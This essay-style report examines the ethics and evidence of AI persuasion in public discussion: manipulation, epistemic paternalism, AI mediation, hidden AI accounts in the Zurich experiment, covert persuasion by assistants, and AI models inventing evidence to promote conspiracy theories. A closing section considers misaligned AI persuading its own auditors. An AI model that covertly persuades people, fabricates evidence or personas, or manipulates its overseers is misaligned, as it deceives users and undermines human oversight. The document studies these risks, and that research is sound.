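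It is similarly unclear whether a machine can intend to manipulate. The Encyclopedia describes an algorithm that tries different content and keeps whatever makes people vote for a certain candidate. It may settle on tactics that would be manipulative if a person had chosen them. Some philosophers would call this manipulation only in a loose sense, or "manipulation-like", while others would blame the designer for not taking enough care. Klenk (2020), in *Digital Well-Being and Manipulation Online*, argues that some newsfeed algorithms do manipulate people, because the algorithms don't intend their methods to reveal reasons. Outsiders can investigate much of this for an AI participant without a theory of machine minds, by asking what the operator told the system to achieve, how it chose between replies, and whether a reply's accuracy affected that choice.

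Most statements about the world can also be judged without settling whether the speaker is sincere. Residents can compare a traffic figure with the council's count whether or not the AI believes it. Statements an AI makes about itself are harder to check. If the AI in version (b) says it weighed both sides and came out in favour of the lane, residents would need to see its instructions, which told it to argue for the lane. If it says it is worried about children cycling to school, nothing residents could obtain, including the instructions, would establish that it feels worry. El-Sayed and colleagues hold that AI has no feelings, so a display of them always risks deceiving people. Even an operator who is less sure does not need the AI to make such remarks, because it can give the number of children who cycle to school instead.

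Sincere people also tend to correct themselves. A neighbour who learns that her traffic figure was wrong will usually say so, and others trust her more because of it. An operator can set up an AI to post its corrections in the same thread as the original claim, where people who read the claim are likely to see them. Residents can then judge from its record whether it corrects mistakes that favoured the lane as promptly as those that counted against it.

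## The view that good results can justify changing beliefs

Another way to judge an AI's influence is by what people believe afterwards. On this view, an AI participant may change a group's beliefs unasked, provided that the members end up with truer beliefs or a fairer agreement and the gain outweighs any wrong done along the way. Suppose a rumour spreads in the town forum that a cycle lane in the next town put three shops out of business. An unlabelled AI account posts the dates on which the shops closed, all before the lane opened. Residents stop believing the rumour, and nobody seems worse off.

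Someone who cares only about honest reasons would also accept this. But suppose residents ignore the dates and are finally convinced by a post from an invented shopkeeper in the next town, who says her trade has never been better. Someone who cares only about honest reasons has to condemn that post, while someone who judges by results might defend it because the rumour was false and the town was about to act on it.

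### Epistemic paternalism

Paternalism means interfering with people for their own good, as seat-belt laws do. In 1991 the philosopher Alvin Goldman applied the idea to beliefs and called it epistemic paternalism. His main example is a judge, who may keep hearsay or evidence of a defendant's past crimes from jurors because they could give it too much weight. Someone who controls evidence should normally share everything relevant, but Goldman argued that jurors can be more likely to reach the truth with less evidence.

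Bullock, in *Knowing and Not-knowing for your own good*, lists three conditions that make a practice epistemically paternalistic:

- It doesn't consult people about whether they want the interference.
- It interferes with their freedom to inquire as they see fit.
- Its purpose, or one of its purposes, is to improve their beliefs or understanding.

Familiar examples include restrictions on school curricula and advertising. Teachers also teach simplifications that are false. For example, they present Newton's mechanics as the whole truth about motion so that students can cope with quantum mechanics later.

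The best argument for not asking first comes from *Epistemic Paternalism* (Ahlstrom-Vij, 2013). People know that everyone is prone to bias, but they overestimate their own reasoning, so they see why others need help but don't accept it themselves. The residents who are surest of the rumour are therefore the least likely to vote for an AI that checks rumours. If their mistake leads the council to drop the lane, their neighbours are harmed too.

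Much of what an AI participant does doesn't need this defence. Joshi, in *Science Communication, Paternalism, and Spillovers*, follows Ahlstrom-Vij in counting something as interference only if it limits people's ability to find and weigh information as they like. Posting the closing dates does not limit anyone in this way, but inventing a shopkeeper or suppressing the real shopkeepers' losses does. Some cases are borderline, such as Joshi's example of a father who distrusts his daughter's judgement and overwhelms her with good reasons to choose law school over philosophy. An AI that posts 60 true claims in an evening is doing something similar.

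Bullock doubts that the position is coherent, because its supporters must explain why giving people truer beliefs justifies interfering with them. If the reason is that truer beliefs make people's lives go better, then instilling false beliefs that do the same is equally justified, such as by exaggerating the dangers of drugs. If true beliefs are valuable regardless of wellbeing, it is hard to see why that would justify interfering with a competent adult. An operator who appeals to good results therefore has to say which results. For example, a cycling group that counts healthier residents as a good result could use it to excuse giving a false accident figure.

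### Evidence that AI can correct false beliefs

The best-known evidence of benefit comes from conversations about conspiracy theories. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (2024), Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand reported a lasting fall in belief after people talked with a chatbot that argued against a theory. Costello, Rabb and colleagues applied the approach to theories that were still developing in *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (2026). Velez and colleagues cite a review by Ben Tappin and others that reports an average reduction of 0.45 standard deviations across nine trials. If the standard deviation were 28 points, as in the earlier cycle-lane example, that would be almost 13 points out of 100.

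The benefit may also reach people who never talk to the AI. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) asked 1,272 people to write a social media post about a conspiracy theory before and after discussing it with an AI. When the AI argued against the theory, the share who would publicly post in its favour fell by 24 percentage points, and the share who would post against it rose by 22. The posts were an exercise, but if people behaved the same way in a real forum, one conversation could improve what many others read.

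These studies provide less evidence about an uninvited AI, because they paid people to hold the conversation. Velez and colleagues tested hidden arguments about basic income, which moved opinions by only 0.034 standard deviations in eight weeks. The comparison is rough, because basic income is a policy question rather than a false belief. Still, the evidence of benefit is much stronger for an AI that people agree to argue with than for one that influences them unnoticed.

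### The Habermas Machine

AI can also help a group without correcting anyone. ArgumentBot, for example, adds arguments that a discussion has missed, as the AI in version (c) does. A more ambitious system tries to bring a divided group to an agreement. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, built it at Google DeepMind and named it the Habermas Machine. If five residents used it to discuss the cycle lane, it would work like this:

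1. Each resident privately writes a short paragraph giving an opinion and the reasons for it.
2. A language model drafts many possible group statements from the five paragraphs.
3. A second model predicts how each resident would rank the drafts. The system counts these predicted rankings as votes in an election and shows residents the most successful drafts.
4. The residents rank those drafts themselves, and each writes a criticism of the winner.
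5. The system drafts new statements that take the criticisms into account, and again selects among them by simulated election.
6. The residents rank the new drafts, then choose between the old winner and the new one.

The process takes about 15 minutes per question. Participants in the experiments knew that an algorithm wrote the statements.

To compare the machine with people, Tessler and colleagues had one member of each of 75 groups act as mediator, with a bonus for every statement the group preferred. Members chose the machine's statement 56 percent of the time, a modest win over amateurs. The researchers also measured agreement as the gap between the percentages of members on each side, so a group split four to one scores 60. Agreement rose by about eight points on average after mediation, but didn't change in groups whose members only read each other's opinions. Opinions also converged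 when a human mediator's statement had won, which suggests that the procedure matters more than having an AI run it.

The machine's statements took minority opinions into account. Minorities made up 29 percent of members on average, and the first statements gave their opinions a weight of 0.29, which rose to 0.36 after the criticisms. Members still moved towards the majority more often than away from it. The team got similar results with 200 people chosen to represent the UK population, but this replication wasn't independent.

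Agreement is a separate benefit from accuracy. The machine doesn't check facts, and Tessler and colleagues acknowledge that ill-informed opinions can produce an ill-informed statement. If all five residents believed the rumour about the shops, they might unanimously endorse it.

Critics also question whether agreement should be the goal. Palomo Hernández, in *Towards Automating Deliberation?*, argues that the designers overvalue it and reduce people to writing and rating opinions in private. Volpe, in *Toward an Artificial Deliberation?*, doubts that a consensus generator fits Habermas's theory. As *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) summarises the point, Habermas did not think that discussion should be organised around reaching consensus. Tessler and colleagues reply that people may endorse a statement as a fair record of their disagreement. That answers the objection about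 consensus but not the one about people taking part in private. Tessler, Evans and colleagues later concede, in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (2026), that people who never deal with each other directly have little chance to build trust. That trust may matter more than a well-written statement to neighbours who have to live with the result.

An AI can also make things worse for the people it is meant to help. *Rethinking AI-Mediated Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making* (2026) reports an experiment with 24 Korean groups, each with three senior members and one junior. In some groups, an AI passed on the junior member's views without revealing whose they were. Juniors took part more, but they felt less safe speaking up and less satisfied, because the seniors dismissed the messages as coming from a machine. An operator who justifies an AI by its results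 has to measure those results and ask the people the AI was meant to help.

### The defence of the Zurich experiment

The Zurich researchers argued that their work benefits society because malicious operators can already use AI to persuade people covertly, and the public needs to know how well this works. That need is real, because if hidden accounts can outperform most human debaters, platforms should find out before a political campaign does. But this benefit is a weak justification for wronging people if there was a harmless way to get most of it.

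Society could have learned a good deal from experiments on volunteers, like the one by Velez and colleagues. *The Social Blindspot in Human-AI Collaboration* (2025) describes groups of three with hidden AI members, in which the recruits had signed up for an online collaboration exercise but didn't know that a teammate might be a machine. In the study reported in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026), an assistant used manipulative tactics on participants in pursuit of a hidden goal, and researchers told them about it afterwards. The researchers in all three cases could study deception without planting false stories in a community that had banned them.

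Volunteers can't fully reproduce how an unsuspecting person defends their own opinion in a forum they care about. Researchers could get close by recruiting a few thousand people to a private debate forum for several months and warning them at the start that some accounts might deceive them. Members would post opinions they really held and award deltas as usual. The researchers could also vary how strongly they worded the warning to estimate how much being on guard protects people.

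The Zurich experiment's distinctive contribution was therefore limited to testing how such accounts perform when nobody has had any warning. It revealed little even about this, because the researchers couldn't separate the effect of the arguments from that of the invented biographies, and they abandoned publication after the outcry. The forum's rule made an angry reaction easy to foresee, and anyone who defends an action by its expected results has to include the risk that the method will ruin those results.

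### Who decides which beliefs are mistaken

Comparing an operator to a judge who withholds evidence from a jury makes the operator look better than it should. A judge excludes evidence under published rules, and lawyers for both sides can object. The operator of a hidden account decides alone what to exclude, and residents don't know that anyone has made that decision. The operator also can't know better than the residents whether safety is worth 40 parking spaces.

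Good results are a more plausible justification for changing beliefs when people can check the claims involved, though mistakes remain. Costello and colleagues used an automated fact-check on the conspiracy theories their participants had named, and it rated 91 percent false and 2 percent true. An AI that argued against all of them would push about 20 people in every thousand away from the truth. That error rate is low, but it would be higher for an operator who chose the targets to suit a campaign.

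Joshi shows that an operator can be right about one matter and still damage someone's beliefs about another. In his example, Mustard correctly believes that Wadsworth killed Green. He doesn't tell Peacock that Scarlett left the house that evening, because he thinks Peacock would make too much of it. He doesn't know that Peacock has other information about Scarlett, including her job in insurance and her gambling debts. If Mustard had told Peacock, Peacock would have realised that Scarlett was involved in Wadsworth's insurance fraud. Joshi calls this an epistemic spillover.

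To avoid spillovers, Mustard would need to know much of what Peacock knows. An operator can't know this about thousands of forum readers. This is a strong argument against withholding evidence. Deception carries a similar risk, since a false fact can combine with other beliefs just as unpredictably. The argument doesn't count against an AI that adds evidence and gives a representative summary of both sides, which is what Joshi recommends.

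### The same method works for falsehoods

Costello and colleagues also tested whether AI could make people believe conspiracy theories. Across four studies, 3,996 Americans each named a theory they were unsure about and discussed it with an AI that argued for or against it. The table gives the average change in belief on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Model and instructions | AI argued for the theory | AI argued against it |
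|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with safeguards removed | +13.6 | −12.1 |
| Standard GPT-4o | +11.9 | −12.9 |
| Standard GPT-4o, told to use only accurate arguments | +4.6 | −11.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, allowed to invent evidence | +23.2 | −17.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro, allowed to invent evidence | +16.1 | −25.3 |
| Grok 4, allowed to invent evidence | +20.9 | −18.5 |

Without the instruction to be accurate, AI promoted the theories about as well as it refuted them. The safeguards on standard GPT-4o made almost no difference. The exception was GPT-5.2. When the researchers told it to promote a theory, it usually argued against that theory, and belief fell by 14 points.

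Some evidence suggests that truth has an advantage. In the first study, 16 percent of people moved by at least 40 points when the AI argued against their theory, compared with 7 percent when it argued in favour. People were also much more willing to post against a theory the AI had just talked them out of than to post in favour of one it had just talked them into. Instructing the AI to be accurate reduced the effect of its arguments for a theory by about two thirds, but barely weakened its arguments against. Some of the effect in favour remained because the AI could still mislead people with a selection of true facts.

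None of this makes it wrong to use AI against a false rumour, but an operator can't treat success in changing people's minds as a sign that their beliefs have improved. "Good results" is also a dangerous rule for a forum to adopt, because people who spread false theories usually think they are correcting a mistake too. A forum would need a way to check the claims that doesn't depend on the operator's confidence.

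### When people learn how they were persuaded

People may abandon a true belief if they discover that someone tricked them into it. A resident who came to support the lane because of Helen's accident may turn against it when she learns that Helen never existed, and may distrust the next real nurse who posts. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* describes a study that tests for this by revealing the assistant's hidden goal to participants, then asking them to evaluate its advice again and report whether their opinion has changed.

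Costello and colleagues' results suggest that the effect of a correction depends on what supports the belief. In their first study, people who had heard the case for a conspiracy theory were told that the AI had misled them, and a second conversation rebutted its false claims. Their belief fell by 19 points, to about 6 points below its level before the first conversation. They may have been reacting to the deception as well as to the new evidence. In the fourth study, however, correcting the AI's false claims did not undo the effect of arguing against a theory, presumably because enough good evidence remained. A resident who gave up the rumour because of the closing dates would still have that evidence after learning that an AI had posted it, whereas one who relied on the invented shopkeeper would have no evidence left.

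Deception is a risky way to produce true beliefs, even if we judge it only by its results. It works only while it goes undetected, and operators can't count on that in a public forum, where posts stay available for anyone to investigate.

### Favouring one side in the wording

An AI that only helps people express themselves can still bias a discussion. Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*, asked models from five families to improve posts on contested subjects while preserving their meaning. The edits consistently shifted posts in particular directions, for example towards gun control and against atheism. A model's stated opinion didn't reliably predict the direction of its edits, since models that spoke favourably of atheism still edited posts against it.

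Small edits to posts can add up. In the mathematical model that Tsirtsis and colleagues use, each person's opinion is a weighted average of their original view and the views they read, and the AI moves every view they read part of the way towards a fixed point. Suppose every resident's opinion of the lane starts at 50 out of 100. Residents give their original view a weight of 20 percent and their neighbours' posts 80 percent, and the AI moves each post a tenth of the way towards 80. The first round of edits moves the posts by 3 points, to 53. But residents then write new posts based on their changed opinions, the AI edits those too, and opinions settle at about 59. Real people don't average opinions so neatly, but the example shows why a bias too small to notice in one post could matter across a forum.

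A mediator that drafts statements for the group can introduce bias in more ways. Tessler and colleagues' 2026 paper identifies three: the drafts may leave out a point of view, the system may predict some members' preferences less accurately than others', and the rule for counting votes may favour one side. Choosing that rule is a choice about values. Suppose four residents would rate a statement 6 out of 7 and a fifth would rate it 1, while all five would rate a blander statement 4. A rule that adds up the ratings picks the first statement, while a rule that protects the least satisfied member picks the second. Palomo Hernández adds that the designers controlled the agenda, since a language model generated the questions and the team removed those likely to cause offence.

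In the 2024 experiments, Tessler and colleagues found no clear link between which way the statements leaned and which way opinions moved. But the estimate was too uncertain to rule out a small effect, and a different operator might want a large one. Members are safer if they can see the rejected drafts and correct the system's guesses about what they would prefer. *Learning to GUIDE the Group* (2026) describes a further safeguard, in which an AI that facilitates discussions follows a rulebook that people can read and cites the rules behind each decision. A shopkeeper who thinks the summary understates her losses could then point to the rule responsible and ask the forum to change it.

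## How strongly AI conversation changes beliefs, and by what means

An AI participant's bias or one-sidedness matters more the further the AI can move people's opinions. Researchers have measured this effect carefully, but mostly in private conversations between one person and one AI, and usually with paid participants. Their results need some adjustment before we can learn much from them about a forum.

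### AI against champion debaters

Hackenburg and colleagues ran the hardest test so far, with four experiments between October 2025 and May 2026 and 18,978 conversations in total. In the first three, participants spent a median of 14 minutes arguing by text about a British policy proposal with either an AI or a human persuader, and were not told which. The AI systems, from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI, were instructed to persuade people by giving them information.

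The researchers gave the human side several advantages. They recruited 56 debaters who had reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, including four world champions. The debaters chose which policies to argue about, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for a top prize of £1,000. The second group was the best 87 people from a persuasion tournament with 1,154 entrants. The third was professional canvassers, who had typically had about 10,000 canvassing conversations in their careers.

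| Human persuaders | Average shift they caused (points out of 100) | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Best performers from the tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The AI systems moved people by about 13 points on average, more than the estimated effect of any individual debater or member of the public. Of the participants who initially opposed a proposal, 48 percent supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24 to 34 percent for the groups of human persuaders.

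In the fourth experiment, participants talked to Claude Opus 4.6 or to a canvasser from a firm that had spent seven years raising money for Save the Children, and then decided how much of a £1 bonus to give the charity. Compared with a neutral chat, the AI raised the average gift by 21 pence and the canvassers by 7 pence. Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, an article for the research organisation Forethought, objects that such small sums may be weak evidence about real donations. When the researchers offered participants a new bonus about four and a half months later, they detected no effect from either the AI or the canvassers.

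The changes in opinion also faded. Five to ten months after the conversations, the researchers resurveyed 2,782 people from the first three experiments. The AI's effect on them had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. A resident whom an AI persuaded to support the cycle lane in spring would probably have returned most of the way to their original view by the time the council voted in winter.

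### The role of sheer volume

These experiments suggest that AI is more persuasive than human debaters mainly because it says more, rather than because it argues better. The AI wrote 294 words per reply in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. When the researchers made the AI write about as briefly and slowly as a debater, its lead over the coached debaters fell from 4.1 points to zero, which still left it as persuasive as some of the best debaters in the world.

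Slowing the AI also reduced the number of checkable claims it made, from about 37 per conversation to about 12. Participants' ratings of how strong its arguments were and how much they had learned each fell by about 12 points out of 100, while their ratings of how well it understood them fell by only about 7. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89 percent of the differences in persuasiveness. A correlation between 13 averages is weak evidence on its own, but it agrees with the result of slowing the AI. The researchers limited speed and length together, so it is unclear which mattered more.

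Even with coaching, human debaters struggled to catch up with the AI. Before they tried again, 43 of them spent eight hours with a tool that let them practise against the AI and see what it would have said at any point in their old conversations. They then made 54 percent more claims, but they had previously made only about three per conversation, so they still made far fewer than the AI. Their persuasiveness rose by one point, which could be due to chance.

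Hackenburg and colleagues offer three possible reasons why more claims persuade more people. Each claim may add a little weight. A longer list may be more likely to include the one argument that matters to a particular person. Or people may treat the number of arguments as a sign that the case is strong. The data cannot separate these explanations, but the difference matters ethically. A shopkeeper who changes her mind because the AI's twentieth point is about delivery times, which matter to her, has responded to a reason. If she changes it because twenty points seem like a lot, twenty bad points might have worked just as well.

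### What made 19 models more persuasive

*The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (2025), an earlier study by an overlapping team, varied the AI instead of its opponents. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues had 76,977 people in the UK discuss one of 707 political issues with one of 19 models. They also checked 466,769 of the models' claims with an AI fact-checker whose ratings agreed closely with those of professionals.

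| Change to the AI | Effect on persuasion (points out of 100) | Effect on the share of claims that were accurate |
|---|---|---|
| Ten times more computing power in the initial training | +1.6 | Higher, when later training was the same |
| A newer version of GPT-4o, thought to be the same size | +3.5 | 12.5 points lower |
| Sending the most persuasive of at least 12 drafts (open models) | +2.3 | 2.2 points lower |
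| Further training on successful conversations (open models) | +0.3, could be chance | 4.9 points higher |
| An instruction to give facts and evidence | +2.3 | 16 points lower for the newer GPT-4o |
| Personalisation | +0.4 | – |

The system chose between drafts in a similar way to the knockout tournament in the Zurich experiment. The researchers trained a second model on more than 56,000 conversations to predict how much each possible reply would change a person's opinion, and the system sent the reply with the largest predicted change. This made Llama 3.1 8B, a free model small enough to run on a laptop, at least as persuasive as the older version of GPT-4o. An operator can therefore build a persuasive AI without access to a leading company's best model, and without that company's safeguards.

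The researchers also compared eight sets of instructions. Telling the model to be as persuasive as it could moved people by 8.3 points, and telling it to provide facts and evidence moved them by 10.6. Two techniques from research on human persuaders, moral reframing and deep canvassing, did worse than the first instruction. Moral reframing presents a policy in terms of the listener's own values, and deep canvassing relies on sympathetic listening and sharing experiences. These techniques may suit people better than they suit an AI, which many users don't expect to have values or experiences.

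The weak effect of personalisation is surprising because people have worried about it since the Cambridge Analytica scandal over the use of Facebook data in political campaigns. The researchers gave models each person's initial opinion and the reasons for it, and in some versions nine further facts, such as age and political party. No method of personalisation added more than one point. This fits the Zurich result, where profiling users made almost no difference. However, neither study tested an assistant that someone had used for years and that could identify which friend's opinion they respected.

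### When persuasive claims are false

The right-hand column of the table gives a reason not to trust an argument just because it is full of facts. Overall, 81 percent of the models' claims were accurate. But when the newer GPT-4o was told to concentrate on facts and evidence, only 62 percent of its claims were accurate, compared with 78 percent under other instructions. Hackenburg and colleagues estimate that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would move people by 15.9 points and make 22.5 claims per conversation. Of those claims, 30 percent, or nearly seven, would be inaccurate, compared with about one in the average setting.

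The false claims don't seem to be what persuaded people. When the researchers told one model to make things up, it made slightly more inaccurate claims but was no more persuasive. The false claims more likely appear because a model pushed to produce many facts runs out of accurate ones and keeps producing claims. If so, a developer could remove most of the false claims without losing much persuasive power, but an operator who measures only persuasion has no reason to remove them.

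The trade-off between persuasiveness and accuracy also does not always hold. In the 2026 experiments, some models were more accurate than the human persuaders and others were far less accurate. The research on conspiracy theories found that instructing an AI to be accurate barely reduced its persuasiveness when it argued against a false belief.

People are poor at detecting an AI persuader's false claims. In the 2026 experiments, the share of a persuader's claims that were false had almost no relation to whether participants felt that their partner had "lied or made things up" (a correlation of 0.05, where 1 would be a perfect match). Participants felt they had learned as much from false claims as from true ones. Costello and colleagues found that people whom an AI had argued towards a conspiracy theory rated it as more informative than did people whom it had argued out of one, and they came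 away with more trust in AI.

On the honest-reasons view, persuasion is acceptable when people can inspect the reasons. People in these experiments could do so in principle, but checking the 37 claims that an AI made in 14 minutes would take about three hours at five minutes per claim. Stafford's *Language models are persuasive* describes a pessimistic outcome in which every political side gathers facts that support its own view, invents them when it can't find any, and finally tries to capture the institutions that produce them. Facts would then lose their value as evidence. Factual claims are still a better basis for changing someone's mind than Helen's invented accident, because another person can show that they are wrong. But the number of factual claims in a message is a poor indicator of its honesty, and a forum that relies on factual argument needs somebody to check them.

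### Eight weeks of hidden persuasion

In all of these experiments, people had agreed to discuss a political subject. Velez and colleagues wanted to know what happens when they haven't, and an assistant has to wait for its chance. They emailed 4.97 million registered voters, of whom 4,423 enrolled, and ran the experiment as follows:

1. For four weeks, everyone used the same assistant for ordinary tasks such as planning trips, so that they would get used to it and come to trust it.
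2. The researchers then randomly divided 3,160 people into three groups. For 1,422 of them, the assistant received a hidden instruction to argue against the person's existing view of universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone with no conditions. The other two groups, of 1,106 and 632 people, kept an assistant with no such instruction.
3. Over the next eight weeks, participants earned $4 for each week in which they had at least ten conversations. The instruction told the assistant to raise basic income at most once per conversation, in a sentence or two, and only where it fitted naturally.
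4. In a final survey, everyone answered three questions about basic income. The group of 632 then had one conversation with an AI that openly argued against their view, while the others chatted about autumn. Everyone then answered the questions again.

Eight weeks of hidden arguments moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations in the intended direction, with a 95 percent confidence interval from zero to 0.069. The single open conversation moved them by 0.36 standard deviations. In the earlier cycle-lane example, where opinions have a standard deviation of 28 points, these effects would be about 1 point and 10 points. The researchers also treated one question, about a payment of $1,500 a month, as if it were a ballot. The open conversation shifted the vote by 21 percentage points, while the hidden arguments shifted it by 1, too little to distinguish from no effect.

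The researchers chose basic income because few people have firm opinions about it and because it connects to everyday subjects such as jobs and money. They expected nearly everyone in the first group to come across it, but after five weeks only a third had. On 9 September they added an economics story to each user's daily news summary in all three groups, and a week later they added suggested conversations about economics to everyone's home page. By the end, 60 percent of the first group had had at least one conversation that mentioned basic income. The researchers estimate that reaching 60 percent would have taken 11 more weeks without these changes, so the figure probably overstates how many users a company could reach covertly.

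The group with the hidden instruction was also slightly more likely to say that the assistant was biased or trying to persuade them, and slightly less willing to recommend it or keep using it. They used it about as much as the others during the study, but they were being paid to. A company that gave its assistant such an instruction might lose some users, since they would be free to leave.

### Why the hidden arguments did so little

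An assistant has no natural way to bring up basic income when someone asks for help with a recipe. If it does so anyway, it will look as strange as Grok did when it answered questions about baseball with claims about South Africa. Basic income was chosen to give the assistant openings, but few conversations offered one. Economic problems came up in 1.8 percent of conversations, and everyday questions about money and work in 4.5 percent. Other political subjects would have been even harder to bring up, since immigration came up in 0.3 percent and abortion in 0.04 percent. The assistant mentioned basic income in about 3.4 percent of the first group's conversations.

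Scarcity explains only part of the result, however. The hidden instruction raised the share of people who heard an argument for the assigned side by 51 percentage points. Dividing the overall effect of 0.034 standard deviations by 0.51 gives an effect of about 0.07 for each person it reached, a fifth of the effect of the open conversation. The researchers also used earlier chats to predict who would give the assistant the most openings. The third of people with the most predicted openings heard more than twice as many arguments as the third with the fewest, but their opinions moved no further.

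Passing mentions may be too weak to change opinions. In a typical conversation, the sentences that named basic income totaled 54 words, compared with 212 in the open chat. This fits the finding that AI persuades by making many claims, because an assistant can't make 37 claims about basic income while helping someone plan a holiday. In the earlier pilot, where Velez and colleagues paid participants to discuss social media itself, the one-sided assistant moved opinions by 0.17 standard deviations, five times the effect of the hidden arguments about basic income.

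The comparison between 0.034 and 0.36 also exaggerates the gap, because the researchers measured the open conversation's effect immediately but measured the hidden arguments' effect in the final survey, when many of those arguments were weeks old. Among people who had given the assistant an opening within a day of that survey, the effect per person reached was 0.14, though this is only a hint because those people were not a random group. The researchers had planned another survey four weeks later but cancelled it because the hidden effect was so small, so nobody knows how much of the 0.36 would have lasted. Judging by how quickly changes in opinion faded in the British experiments, much of it would have faded within months.

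### The dispute over real-world influence

Several writers conclude that attention limits AI's influence more than persuasive skill does. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, calls persuasiveness the "easy" part and getting someone's attention the hard part. Simon cites an estimate by Zhongren Chen and colleagues that, including the cost of reaching people, AI costs between $48 and $75 per voter persuaded, compared with $100 for traditional methods. The saving is useful but modest because reaching people still costs money, even though AI can write an argument almost for free.

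In *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, Tadepalli (2026) argues that the studies test "easy-mode persuasion", because participants volunteered to read long messages and may not care much about the subject. Tadepalli finds almost no sign of AI persuasion succeeding outside the studies. In OpenAI's first report on covert influence operations that used its models, none of the five operations scored above 2 on a six-point scale of how far such campaigns spread. Some used ChatGPT to write replies to their own posts because nobody else was replying.

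Linch takes a similar position but defines persuasion more broadly, to include building relationships, attracting attention and shaping what a society regards as normal. By this standard, Linch's best guess is that current AI falls between an average person and an average professional. Linch gives the lack of visible influence more weight than the experiments, but suspects that the experiments understate what the models can do, because researchers have ethical limits that propagandists don't.

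The lack of visible influence deserves some weight, but less than these writers give it. Reports on influence operations cover only those that somebody caught, and successful ones may be harder to catch. Anyone judging by what they see online would also miss a shift of one or two percentage points, which could still decide a close vote. If 4,960 out of 10,000 people in a town supported the cycle lane, a one-point shift would add 100 supporters, enough for a majority. Velez and colleagues say that effects as small as the ones they found could matter in a close election.

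Rival campaigns can use the same tools and cancel out some of each other's gains, so scale doesn't automatically favour one side. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that the companies that build the best models would still have a great deal of power, since they can decide which positions their models will argue for. More hopefully, they also suggest that cheap persuasion could help small charities and local activists compete with richer opponents. In the town, for example, a shopkeeper with no budget could answer a well-funded cycling group.

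Hackenburg and colleagues also warn that an AI system pursuing its own aims could influence the people who audit it. The online essay *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations* describes a hypothetical system that could target a person, their allies and everything they read. The person might be unable to avoid AI even if they tried. The argument about attention is not very reassuring here, because an auditor can't ignore the AI the way a voter can ignore a chatbot. Auditors have to read what the AI writes, often at length and every day, which is much closer to the conditions in which AI persuades best.

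No experiment described here directly tests whether an AI could persuade an engineer to approve an unsafe system. Participants moved 13 points on a policy they had little stake in, which may tell us little about what an engineer would do. An engineer can also run tests instead of taking the AI's word. The more relevant finding is that people couldn't sense which claims were false, because an overseer who relies on an impression of honesty would have the same problem.

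### Evidence from the 2026 midterm elections

NPR's *Getting campaign text messages ahead of midterms?* (2026) describes companies that trained bots to sound like candidates and text with thousands of people at once for the US midterm elections of November 2026. People in the industry disagreed about whether this would transform campaigning or leave an annoying tool no better. According to Tadepalli, one campaign reported that only 1.7 percent of the voters it targeted replied to its chatbots, and that 10 to 20 percent of those stayed engaged for an hour or more, or about two or three of every thousand people targeted. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* reports that campaigns used the technology to hear from more voters and only sometimes to persuade them.

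Few voters went to AI for advice. *What We Now Know About AI and Elections* (Bode and Groome, 2026) cites a Pew survey in which 8 percent of US adults said they had used a chatbot for information about the election. It also reports research by Jonathan Nagler of New York University, who found that people asked chatbots for political facts, such as the date of an election, much more often than for judgements about whom to vote for. Velez and colleagues quote Anthropic's own figures, which show that elections or voting came up in about 0.5 percent of US conversations with Claude in late September. Users asked for a recommendation on how to vote in only about one conversation in 10,000.

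Tadepalli also compares the election results with the polls. Campaigns spent at least $187 million on advertisements made with AI, and Republicans accounted for about 90 percent of that. If the advertisements had worked, Republicans should have done better than the polls predicted, but the polls underestimated Democrats by about four points in key races. This is weak evidence about conversation, because an advertisement is a one-way message even if AI made it, polls can be wrong for many reasons, and Republicans might have done worse without the advertisements. Opposition to AI data centres also helped shape key races, according to *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026), which reports that Democrats won control of Congress and that groups in favour of AI struggled to turn their spending into victories.

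The midterms are therefore evidence against AI conversation already swinging elections by large amounts, but they can't rule out an effect of one percentage point or less. A campaign could test for an effect that small by having a bot text a random half of its contact list and then surveying both halves.

### From a private chat to a forum

None of these experiments involved a group, and the effect on each person could be smaller in a forum. Most people who open a thread read it without replying, so for them an AI's post is a one-way message. In the 2025 study, reading a 200-word message by GPT-4o moved people by 6.1 points, and a conversation with the same model was 41 percent more persuasive. Participants were also paid to read the message, while someone scrolling through 80 comments about a cycle lane may give each one a few seconds.

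An AI also loses some of its speed advantage on a forum. The 2026 experiments prevented people from copying and pasting, and they had to compose each reply while their partner waited. A forum debater can take an evening to look up three traffic surveys and paste in the figures. A hidden AI account, meanwhile, has to slow down, because posting 294 words within a second would give it away. The Zurich researchers made theirs wait at least ten minutes. In a town forum, the AI would also be competing with people whom residents already know. Hackenburg and colleagues tested only strangers, and caution that the AI's lead may not extend to persuaders whom people trust.

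In a group, other members can also argue back against an AI. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments in which participants discussed a matter of opinion, such as whether to exercise in the morning or the evening, with a partner they believed was either an AI or a person. An AI wrote all the replies. People who thought they were talking to an AI argued less, because they saw little point in trying to change its mind, and it persuaded them more. In a forum, unlike in a private chat, another member might raise the objection that such a person leaves out, and everyone who reads the thread could benefit.

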